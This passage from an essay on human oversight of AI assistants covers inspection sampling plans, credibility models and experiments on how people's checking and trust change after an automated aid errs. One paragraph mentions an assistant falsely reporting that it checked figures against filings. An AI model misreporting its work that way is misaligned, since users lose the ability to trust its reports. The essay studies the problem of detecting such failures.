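Factories met the same problem with goods on a production line, and settled on never stopping completely. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes a plan that Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published in 1943. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are good, and from then on checks only a random fraction f. As soon as one of those turns out to be defective, the inspector goes back to checking everything until i in a row are good again. If each item is defective with probability p, independently of the others, the long-run fraction inspected is

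F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that i items in a row are good. When defects are rare, this chance is close to 1 and F is close to f. When defects are common, the chance is close to 0 and the inspector checks nearly everything.

Suppose the analyst requires 130 clean briefs in a row before cutting back to checking one in ten. In the long run, they will check 11% of briefs if the assistant's error rate is 0.1%, 29% if it is 1%, 61% if it is 2%, and 99% if it is 5%. The share of briefs that go out wrong is p × (1 − F), where p is the error rate and F is the share checked. With these settings, that share never exceeds 0.84%, almost exactly the break-even rate, whatever the value of p, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate p to get this guarantee.

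After each caught error, they return to full checking for at least 130 briefs. At 28 minutes each, that takes 61 hours, a tenth of which they would have spent checking anyway. If the assistant errs in 1% of briefs, another error will usually interrupt the run, and the average return to full checking lasts 269 briefs. In the table, the remaining checking time for an analyst at 1% was four hours, or about twelve with imperfect checks. Much of the gap arises because Dodge's inspector has only two levels of checking and ignores a long good record, so an analyst who has seen ten errors in a thousand drafts would have to react to the next one exactly as a beginner does.

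Hryniewicz calls this switch after a single defect the plan's weakest point. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed a version that keeps sampling after one defect and returns to full inspection only if another appears among the next k inspected items, with k usually equal to i. With k = 130, 12% of caught errors would trigger a return to full inspection if the assistant errs in 0.1% of briefs, and 73% would if it errs in 1%. Because this version reacts slowly to a sudden deterioration, they also proposed checking the next four items in full after any defect. Checking the next four items is probably the least laborious sensible habit in this literature for a user who has just caught an assistant in an error.

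A plan that Belyaev published in 1975 comes closest to the Bayesian count. During full inspection, each new defect adds i good items to the number the inspector still has to see. With i set to 118, this matches the table, where each error delayed the end of checking by 118 drafts. If the true error rate is at or above one in 118, the inspector ends up checking everything indefinitely, which is right when every check is a full one and stopping would mean accepting an error rate above break-even.

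Dodge's guarantee depends on p being stable. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the defects that get out when p is not stable, though for the analyst's settings the limit rises from 0.84% to 6.4%. The worst case is a process that makes only good items during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling. On average, nine bad items get out before the inspector samples the tenth, and full inspection then passes 130 good ones. Hryniewicz notes that critics find this unrealistic, because it would take an "evil demon" who always knew what the inspector was doing. A silent model update could arrive just after the analyst returns to sampling without anyone timing it. It would also let out nine wrong briefs on average before the analyst sampled a wrong one, whatever the new version's error rate.

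*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that works even if errors change in response to inspection. An expert reviews every AI decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. An error found in a random spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents many errors that nobody reviewed. With a spot-check rate of 5% and a target of letting 10% of errors through, such an error raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold lowers it. Correct decisions don't move the threshold, so a good record alone never reduces checking. The method's guarantee covers the share of errors that escape review, within a margin that shrinks as errors accumulate. At a 5% spot-check rate, the guarantee is meaningless until there have been more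 than 20 errors, so the method suits a company processing thousands of decisions but is of little use to someone who sees three wrong briefs a year.

### Mistakes and lies

So far, a wrong figure has counted only as evidence about the assistant's reliability. It could also be evidence about the assistant's motive, in which case one falsehood can justify a much larger change in the estimated error rate.

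Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who depends on an informant without knowing what the informant wants. The informant may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants and always reports truthfully, or an enemy, who gains when the listener goes wrong. The listener can learn which only from the informant's conduct, so an enemy has reason to build credibility by telling the truth for a while, then lie when enough is at stake.

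Bayes' rule gives a very different result for this informant than for the assistant in the table. Suppose the listener is 90% sure that the informant is a friend and thinks an enemy would lie half the time. One true report raises the 90% to 95%. One lie lowers it to zero, and no number of later true reports can raise it again. A good record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an enemy would have built one too. The listener should be most careful when the stakes are highest, even after a long run of accurate reports.

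This total loss of credibility depends on friends never being wrong. If they sometimes are, a false report no longer settles the matter. Say that one informant in a thousand is an enemy who lies half the time, and that friends make honest errors in 1% of reports. After one false report, the chance of having an enemy is only 5%. If friends made that kind of error once in ten thousand reports, it would be 83%. What matters is how often an honest source would have said the same false thing. With an old quarter's net income, that is quite often. It is harder to find an innocent explanation if an assistant reports that it compared each figure with the filings and the log shows that it never opened them. (Harder, but not impossible, since language models also produce false accounts of their own work by mistake.)

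Courts have long argued over this distinction under the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, which treats a witness who was false about one point as false about all. Judge Carlos Bea defended it for a US appeals court in an asylum case, *Li v. Holder* (2013). Enying Li said that China had persecuted her for her religion and had also forced her to have an abortion. Her account of the religious persecution contained contradictions. She said she had attended a house church for nineteen months but had not been baptised because baptism required six to twelve months of attendance. The court allowed the immigration judge to disbelieve the abortion claim as well. As Bea states it, the maxim covers only falsehoods that are material and conscious, and it permits total disbelief without requiring it. He also worried that if lies about one claim could not damage another, applicants would make as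 many claims as possible and hope that one survived. The dissenting judge objected that the contradictions had nothing to do with the abortion claim.

Six years earlier, another appeals court had called the doctrine "discredited". In *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), Judge Richard Posner faulted an immigration judge for treating innocent mistakes and trivial inconsistencies like material lies. He wrote that few trials would reach a judgment if every slip justified disbelieving a witness entirely. For example, the immigration judge had inferred that the applicant forged an affidavit because it and the applicant's own statement both misspelled "diehard" as "die heart". Posner found that this spelling is common in Cameroon, where the applicant came from, so the two errors had a common but innocent cause.

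Posner was drawing on the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called the maxim "in itself worthless", as *Turner v. State* quotes him. Wigmore thought one form of it held some truth, but too obvious to need saying, and that the other forms were untrue to life. A Maine court had made a similar objection in *Parsons v. Huff*, writing that the same witness may be "true as to one fact, false as to another" and that the jury should weigh each statement. In *Commonwealth v. Billings* (1867), Massachusetts declined to adopt the maxim as a rule of evidence, even for witnesses who had deliberately lied about something material.

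The maxim's critics are right about mistakes, but Sobel's model supports its defenders on some lies. Disbelieving everything after one falsehood is rational when an honest source would almost never have said it, when the same motive would apply to the source's other statements, and when the listener can't check those statements before acting on them. Li's case nearly met the last condition, because asylum claims often rest on the applicant's word. A brief on three companies doesn't meet it, because an analyst who believed nothing in the draft could still look up all nine figures. If most were right, the analyst would still finish much sooner than by writing the brief by hand.

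## Do people check more after catching an error, and for how long?

If the analyst followed the counting rule, they would check more after finding the wrong net income figure, and the extra checking would shrink a little with each brief over the next hundred or so. To test whether people behave this way, researchers have to produce an error at a known moment and record what people look at afterwards. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology did this with a simulated spacecraft.

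### One wrong diagnosis

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) taught 88 engineering students to supervise a life-support system that keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits. When part of the system breaks, an alarm turns red, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid proposes a diagnosis and carries out the repair once the operator confirms it. Before confirming, the operator can click on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see their readings for ten seconds each. Verifying each diagnosis required certain readings, and the researchers measured checking as the share of these that each student opened. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so checking competed with other work.

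The students spent about four hours learning the system and how to diagnose its faults by hand, and had to pass a test on another day. The researchers then introduced the aid, said it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned the students always to check its diagnoses. For half the students, chosen at random, the aid got the first fault wrong. It then got either 5 faults right over one half-hour block or 20 over four, before giving every student a wrong diagnosis.

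Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 (20.4%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (4.5%) who had seen it fail once. Reichenbach and colleagues compared how checking developed in the two groups that had the long sessions. Students who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, and the others opened 92.0%. The gap did not measurably change over the four blocks, and the groups did not differ measurably in how long they took to accept or reject a diagnosis.

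The extra checking that remained after the early error was tiny. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report the same experiment in more detail and add that verifying a diagnosis took two to four readings. Over 20 faults, the difference between 92.0% and 97.4% therefore amounts to about two to four extra clicks in two hours. Students who had experienced the early error were also about a quarter as likely as the others to follow the next wrong diagnosis.

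The drop from 20.4% to 4.5% is based on few people, though. If one more student with an early failure had followed the final wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level. The drop also seems too large for a few extra clicks to explain. The early failure may have changed how attentively students read the numbers as well as how many they opened.

### Looking without seeing

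Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the readings that would have exposed it, while the other 5 had. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had been. Four of these 5 could not report them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but it had been much lower than normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall everything they had checked.

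Five people is a small sample, but an earlier experiment with the same simulator had a similar result. Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error had slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. They seem to have kept opening the readings, as their training required, but stopped taking in the numbers.

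The share of evidence that someone opens can therefore overstate how well they check. The number of look-ups was a good measure for Lijo's AI reviewer, which corrected the wrong figure every time it had looked up a line that exposed it. A tired analyst who opens the filings for the fortieth brief may be more like the students. The analyst would spend the full 28 minutes and could still miss that a net income figure came from an old quarter.

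### Two feedback loops

Reichenbach and colleagues expected two feedback loops to govern checking. In the positive loop, a correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust, and the operator then checks a little less. Because the aid is usually right, this saves effort without causing problems, which encourages the operator to check even less next time. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and the operator checks more. The researchers expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect than a single success.

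The students' trust ratings largely followed this pattern. Among students who saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped sharply when the aid failed. Among those who saw an early failure, trust dropped immediately and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The researchers estimate that making up for one failure took about 20 correct diagnoses. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

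Students who saw the aid fail early kept opening nearly all the readings even as they came to trust it again. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects what operators do for longer than it affects how much they say they trust the system.

The evidence for the positive loop is much weaker. Students who had never seen the aid fail also kept checking at a steady rate, however often it was right. Six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and only 3 of 22 after 20, whereas the positive loop predicts an increase. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that successes made students careless. If nothing was reducing how much students checked, it is less surprising that the extra checking after a failure lasted.

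The experiment was also too short to show whether students stayed vigilant or slowly relaxed. Under the counting rule, an analyst who has caught one error in 100 drafts and then catches another should check the next draft for 4.2 minutes, and should still check for 3.3 minutes after 20 clean drafts. A student who reasoned the same way would have had little reason to relax by the end of the session. The only hint of fading is that none of the 22 students with an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, while 2 of 22 did after 20. That difference too could be chance.

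Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions compressed into a few hours what takes months or years in a real control room. Their earlier experiment also suggests that whether people keep checking depends on how easy it is. Over time, students in that experiment stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, though they kept opening the essential ones for simple faults. For the most complex faults, verifying a diagnosis also required trying out changes to the system and watching the result. Students often skipped this step, especially with the most automated version of the aid.

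### The checking stays with the part that failed

A wrong net income figure might make the analyst check the other figures, the assistant's summary of each company's strategy, or everything the assistant writes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested how widely a failure affects checking, again with the simulated spacecraft. Their aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. An operator could check the alarm by looking at the readings while everything seemed fine, and check the diagnosis by looking at them after an alarm.

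The researchers warned all 24 students that the aid could fail, and later excluded one for not following the procedure. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training. The experimenter told students after each training unit how well they had detected faults, so that they would notice the misses. In the test session, these students opened 19 readings a minute while the aid reported no problem, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned.

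The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice before the system became extremely critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. A single real miss had apparently taught the first group what the second had learned in training. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the first difference is too large to attribute to chance.

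The missed alarms had no visible effect on how students checked the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. (The 92% and 97.4% in the other experiment counted only the essential readings, so they are not comparable.) The aid then misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, in about equal proportions in the two groups, even though the aid had twice failed to raise the alarm in the test session, most recently for the fault just before. During the earlier faults, the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

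An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, used wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms and had a matching result. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that the aid could fail, but they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid reported no problem. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, which is why the researchers ran the later experiment with missed alarms.

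Bahner and colleagues consider this selectivity desirable, because operators need to distinguish an aid's reliable functions from its unreliable ones. Someone who kept a separate error record for each kind of task would also check this way. It adds little checking, since an analyst who has caught a wrong figure would look up more figures but read the rest of the brief as before. But catching one error does not protect the analyst against errors of another kind. If the assistant also invents reasons for a fall in profits, the analyst may not start checking its reasons until they catch an invented one. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function.

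The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following an aid's wrong advice. These training results are consistent with that conclusion, because training only reduced how often students followed wrong advice, and only for the function that had failed. The experiments also support the review on instructions, because every student had heard that the aid could fail, and many still followed it when it did.

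### Doubts in recorded conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how people respond to chatbots in real conversations, without a training session or planned failure. It covers 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of conversations. A language model sorted the messages by whether the user asked for support ("What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"), disputed the answer by calling it wrong or offering a correction, or carried on. About a quarter of the messages did not respond to a checkable claim, and Biswas and Lin left these out of most analyses. Asking for support and disputing both count as scrutiny, which followed 28.7% of the remaining answers.

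After adjustment for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation, users who had scrutinised one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinise the next than users who had accepted it. Doubting one answer may make users more likely to doubt the next, but the same gap can arise without any such effect if some conversations contain more scrutiny than others.

Suppose that users scrutinise 70% of answers in a quarter of conversations and 15% in the rest, and that within a conversation, scrutinising one answer doesn't affect whether they scrutinise the next. The overall rate is then 29%, close to the real one. Users who have just scrutinised an answer are probably in a conversation with the 70% rate, so on average they scrutinise the next answer 48.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% after accepting an answer. This gap of almost 28 points comes entirely from differences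 between conversations.

To separate the two explanations, Biswas and Lin compared each reply with the average for its own conversation. The link between successive doubts then almost disappeared.

| Method | Change in scrutiny after scrutinising the previous answer |
|---|---|
| All conversations pooled | +25.5 points |
| Within conversations, any length | −2.9 points |
| Within conversations, at least 5 exchanges | about 0 |
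| Within conversations, at least 8 exchanges | +2.7 points |
| Within conversations, at least 10 exchanges | +3.9 points |
| Within conversations, at least 5 exchanges, with a correction for short conversations | +7.6 points |

Comparing each reply with its own conversation's average biases the estimate downwards when conversations are short, so the negative figure does not mean that doubting one answer makes people trust the next one more. If a conversation has two replies and one is above the average, the other must be below it. The bias shrinks as conversations get longer, which probably explains why the estimates rise, although people who keep talking for ten exchanges may also differ from those who stop after three.

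Cutting a conversation in half roughly doubles the bias, so the correction in the last row doubles the estimate from whole conversations and subtracts the average estimate from their halves. This should cancel the bias. But half of a five-exchange conversation contains only two or three replies, so the corrected estimate of 7.6 is unreliable. The true figure is probably above zero and well below 25.5.

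A second method supports the same conclusion. Users disputed 34.6% of answers that came right after one they had disputed, compared with 10.1% after one they had accepted. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, 18.3 points of this 24.6-point gap remained, so only 6.3 points depended on the order. In the same comparison for requests for support, order accounted for 2.8 of 13.6 points. Users were also only slightly more likely to ask for support after disputing an answer (10.4%) than after accepting one (8.2%), although a message that both disputed an answer and asked for support counted as a dispute.

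Conversations may differ because some users are more sceptical or because some tasks invite more questions. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, 14.0% of those about technical help were in the most heavily scrutinised tenth, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. Conversations may also differ because the assistant keeps getting things wrong in some of them. The data do not record whether any answer was correct, so a user who disputes four answers in a row might be stubborn or might have received four wrong answers. The same uncertainty affects the 6.3 points that depend on order. If a user points out a bug and the assistant's new code has the same bug, the user will dispute it again without having become more suspicious.

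The logs could also miss a lasting effect. They do not record checks made elsewhere, such as opening a filing in another tab. And because the analysis follows conversations rather than people, it cannot link a user's scepticism this week to an error they caught last week. The logs are therefore good evidence against a large jump in visible scrutiny from one message to the next, but they provide almost no evidence on whether an error on Monday changes how the analyst checks on Thursday.

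### Who opens another tab

Yazan and colleagues recorded some of the checking that doesn't appear in chat logs. Of the 199 people in their chatbot experiment, 82 opened at least one page that was not an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others.

In the researchers' model, a participant whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening such a page for a given question. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference. Participants opened more pages for questions they thought were hard for a chatbot, but differences between questions mattered far less than differences between participants.

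Checking did not increase over the six questions, as it should have if catching errors made people check more, since half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong if anything checked slightly less. But this was a weak test. Nobody told participants which answers were wrong, so many errors went uncaught. The 63 who never opened a page had little chance of catching an error that way, and the 82 who always did could not check more often. Only the remaining 54 could have visibly changed their habits after catching an error. Participants rated their trust at the end, so those ratings may also partly reflect errors they had already caught.

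Opening more pages did not make participants more accurate on average. Yazan and colleagues think people often settled for a single page that agreed with the chatbot. The students who opened the right readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis did something similar, except that a web page can itself be wrong.

More participants said they checked selectively than their browsing suggests. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. About half as many opened pages for some questions and not others, though some participants may have checked with another AI tool instead.

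Similar caution applies to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), which surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about how they dealt with false but plausible answers from chatbots. About half (49%) said these answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some respondents (38%) said they always verified what a chatbot told them, while 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.

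A quarter of the participants said they decided whether to check based on how serious a mistake would be. One person checked information for a university essay but not when being wrong was acceptable. Some who said they verified everything also admitted to accepting the chatbot's summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their figures cannot show how many of the 38% began checking because of an error. A few participants did describe such a change, including one who had "started to critically question things much more". Others seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a false answer.

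### From operators to everyday users

Only the spacecraft experiments compare people who met an error with similar people who did not, so they are the best evidence that an error causes extra checking. They are also the least like ordinary use of an assistant. The students had instructions to check everything, knew exactly which readings would settle a diagnosis, and could make most checks in a few clicks. If they ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red, so they soon found out that the aid had failed. An analyst may have none of these advantages, and no alarm goes off when a brief is sent with the wrong net income figure.

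Effort is probably the most important difference. Two to four extra clicks over two hours are easy to keep up, and a student who stopped making them would have saved almost no effort. Reading a brief against the filings takes the analyst 28 minutes longer than skimming it. The positive loop, which hardly showed in the students' checking, could have a much larger effect here, because each clean brief would seem to show that the 28 minutes had been wasted. The students also failed to complete the laborious checks for complex faults, which suggests that the analyst might not keep up the full reading either. The experiments therefore do not support multiplying 28 minutes by fifty briefs to estimate the time that one caught error is likely to add.

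The students also started from a high level of checking. Everyday users who already check everything can't check much more after an error, and those who never check may not catch one unless somebody else points it out. The people most likely to change are those who check some of the time, like the 54 in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. The best guess from the Berlin experiments is that they would check modestly more, focusing on the kind of output that was wrong. We don't know how long the increase would last when each check takes minutes, because none of these studies followed the same people for more than a few hours after an error.

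## Do people stop using the assistant instead, and after which errors?

An analyst who has caught an error can go back to writing the briefs by hand instead of checking the assistant's work more. The best-known evidence that people give up useful tools this way comes from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on algorithm aversion.

### Giving up the better forecaster

In three of the five studies, participants in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read a few facts about a real business student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. In the other two studies, which ran online, participants ranked US states by how many airline passengers departed from them.

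In four of the studies, the researchers varied what participants did first. Some watched the model make 15 forecasts (10 in the airline task), some made the same number themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. All but the control group learned the true answers as they went. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's forecasts or a human's, which were usually their own but in one study came from someone who had done the task earlier. In the first study, the bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

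In all four studies, participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it. The paper's test statistics imply that people who had forecast students' results themselves and watched the model do the same chose the model about 40 percentage points less often than people who had not seen it. The gap was about 24 points when the alternative was another person's forecasts, and 13 to 16 points in the airline task. Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% had seen the model do better.

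Confidence in the model also fell. In the first study, it averaged 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen the model's forecasts, and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors. Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They may have lost more confidence in the model because they expected it to keep making errors.

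People were right to lose some confidence in the model. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually got 6. People who had watched it forecast expected 15, still more than twice the true number. With experience, people's expectations of their own forecasts fell about as steeply, from 17 states to 8 or 9, when they actually got 2. They still expected the model to get more states right than they would.

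Their choices are harder to defend. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it err bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Across all five studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

These experiments did not test how people react to a single mistake. In the admissions task, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and came within five percentiles in fewer than two forecasts out of ten, so someone who watched 15 forecasts would have seen about a dozen that missed by more than that. In the airline task, the model was off by about four places in a ranking of 50, and fewer people abandoned it. Larger errors may drive more people away, but the two tasks also differed in who took part, how many forecasts they saw and how many forecasts their choice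 applied to.

### When people prefer the algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm err often prefer it to human judgment. Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups chose the model more often than the human. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and could then revise their guess. Participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. People also relied more on advice attributed to an algorithm when they forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. Researchers in the field whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

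People's preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, and when they were experts. National-security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Both conditions apply to the analyst, who knows the subject and could write the brief alone, so the analyst is more likely to give up the assistant than most participants in these experiments. But the weight-guessing experiment cannot show how people react to an error, because participants got only one piece of advice and it was almost perfect.

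Watching an algorithm perform can also make people rely on it more. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which 1,511 people predicted whether couples from speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants gave a probability, saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time in testing, and could then revise their own. About half learned the outcome after each couple, and they revised their predictions further toward the AI's than the others did, by 0.27 to 0.30 standard deviations.

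The result may differ from Dietvorst's because speed-dating participants could adjust how much they relied on the AI each time, instead of choosing either the AI or themselves for every later forecast. The yes-or-no outcomes may also have made errors harder to see. A forecast that gives a couple a 70% chance of meeting again looks right if they do, while a percentile forecast that is off by 23 points looks wrong.

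Although reliance rose on average, it fell after particular errors. Sometimes a participant's first guess was closer to the truth than the AI's prediction, so moving toward the AI made it worse. The further participants had moved in such a case, the less they moved toward the AI's prediction for the next couple, and the less accurate their next prediction was. This drop in reliance appeared only among people who learned the outcomes, which fits a reaction to having been misled. Those people also went directly against the AI's advice about twice as often as the others, in 6.6% of predictions compared with 3.2%. Ahn and colleagues had not planned these analyses, which looked only one prediction ahead. The result is decent evidence that people rely less on the AI after it misleads them, but the effect could be gone by the second couple.

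### What one error does, and what five do

A betting game better shows how the damage grows with the number of errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and could judge them only by the stated confidence.

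On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time and was usually more confident when it was right. After ten ordinary questions, some participants got a run of questions on which the AI was wrong but reported a confidence of 70% to 100%. All later questions were ordinary.

| Confidently wrong answers | Estimated change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings after the errors |
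|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | $2.07 |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | $1.88 |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | $1.93 |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | $1.58 |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | $1.47 |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | $1.18 |

One confidently wrong answer lowered bets by half a cent, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 1.3 cents to a slight rise. Three wrong answers lowered bets by 0.8 cents, and five lowered them by 1.4 cents. These results do little to support the claim that one error destroys trust. People who had seen one confidently wrong answer still bet over 90% as much as people who had seen none, and bets clearly fell only after several errors.

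The loss lasted. Participants who had seen five confident errors bet no more after question 40 than before it, although the AI had returned to normal long before. The gap after one error also stayed at 0.4 cents to the end, but a gap that small may be noise.

Participants bet on their own verdicts, so someone certain that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. This may explain why bets fell less after nine errors than after five. After nine confident errors in a row, some participants had probably learned to call confident answers wrong, and they kept misjudging answers when the AI returned to normal. Up to question 40, participants who had seen the nine errors judged only 72% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen no confident errors. So part of their lost earnings came from misjudging the AI's answers rather than from betting too little.

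Participants had also seen the AI make errors before the single confident one. It would have been wrong about three times in the previous ten questions, with low confidence. By the counting rule, a fourth error in the eleventh answer raises the estimated error rate from 30% to 36%, so a small reaction was reasonable. An analyst who finds the first wrong figure in a hundred briefs has more reason to revise their estimate.

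Participants in the betting game had to keep judging the AI's answers. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, came closer to testing whether people would still use an AI tool after seeing it fail. They had 577 US adults watch a tool turn ten text descriptions into diagrams, failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them, so someone who gives it a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents.

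Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Taken literally, these bids imply that they gave the tool a 54%, 48% and 42% chance of success, after watching it succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The bids may be low because participants had to write the descriptions themselves and may have doubted they could. Between one error and five, the implied chance fell by 12 points while the observed success rate fell by 40, so within this range people reacted to more errors gradually and, if anything, too little.

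We can't tell from the experiment how much the first error lowered bids, because every participant saw at least one error. If people who had seen ten perfect diagrams would have bid 45 cents, the first error caused most of the drop, but if they would have bid 29 cents, it mattered about as much as any other error.

Neither experiment let participants check the tool's output, so some people who would lower their bids in an experiment would probably respond at work by checking more.

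### Failing at something easy

Some errors may discourage people from using an assistant more than others of the same size. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI much as they would a person, and treat failure at an easy task as a sign of general weakness.

When judging a person, it is reasonable to treat failure on an easy question as stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. Suppose a strong maths student fails 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% and 80%. If a student is equally likely to be either, one failure on a hard question raises the chance that the student is weak from 50% to 67%, while one failure on an easy question raises it to 91%. The same inference would be wrong for an AI whose failures are unrelated to what people find easy, because the two failures would be equally informative.

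Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 questions from international school maths tests to ChatGPT (version 3.5, from August 2023, now long out of date) and to people recruited online. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the questions that people found hard. Participants expected it to be. They were asked to predict performance, 911 of them for ChatGPT and 222 for a randomly chosen person. For each 10-point rise in a question's human failure rate, their predictions fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. When participants then saw ChatGPT fail a question, they lowered their expectations for other questions more if the failed one was easy for people.

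Researchers ran a field experiment to test whether such judgments affect use. They studied Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Its answers are usually useful, but it sometimes misunderstands the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. The researchers collected pairs of real exchanges in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one a more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents either the reasonable errors or the unreasonable ones.

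Belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after unreasonable errors than after reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Later, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it. The difference in link choice is reliable, but the difference in later use is based on very few people.

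It is less clear whether the parents were mistaken. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey is a good chatbot despite its strange errors, so people who rejected it lost something. But the parents could not know that, and one chatbot is not enough to tell whether strange errors are a bad sign in general. Researchers would have to compare many chatbots to see whether those that make errors like confusing car seats with baby food are also worse at other tasks.

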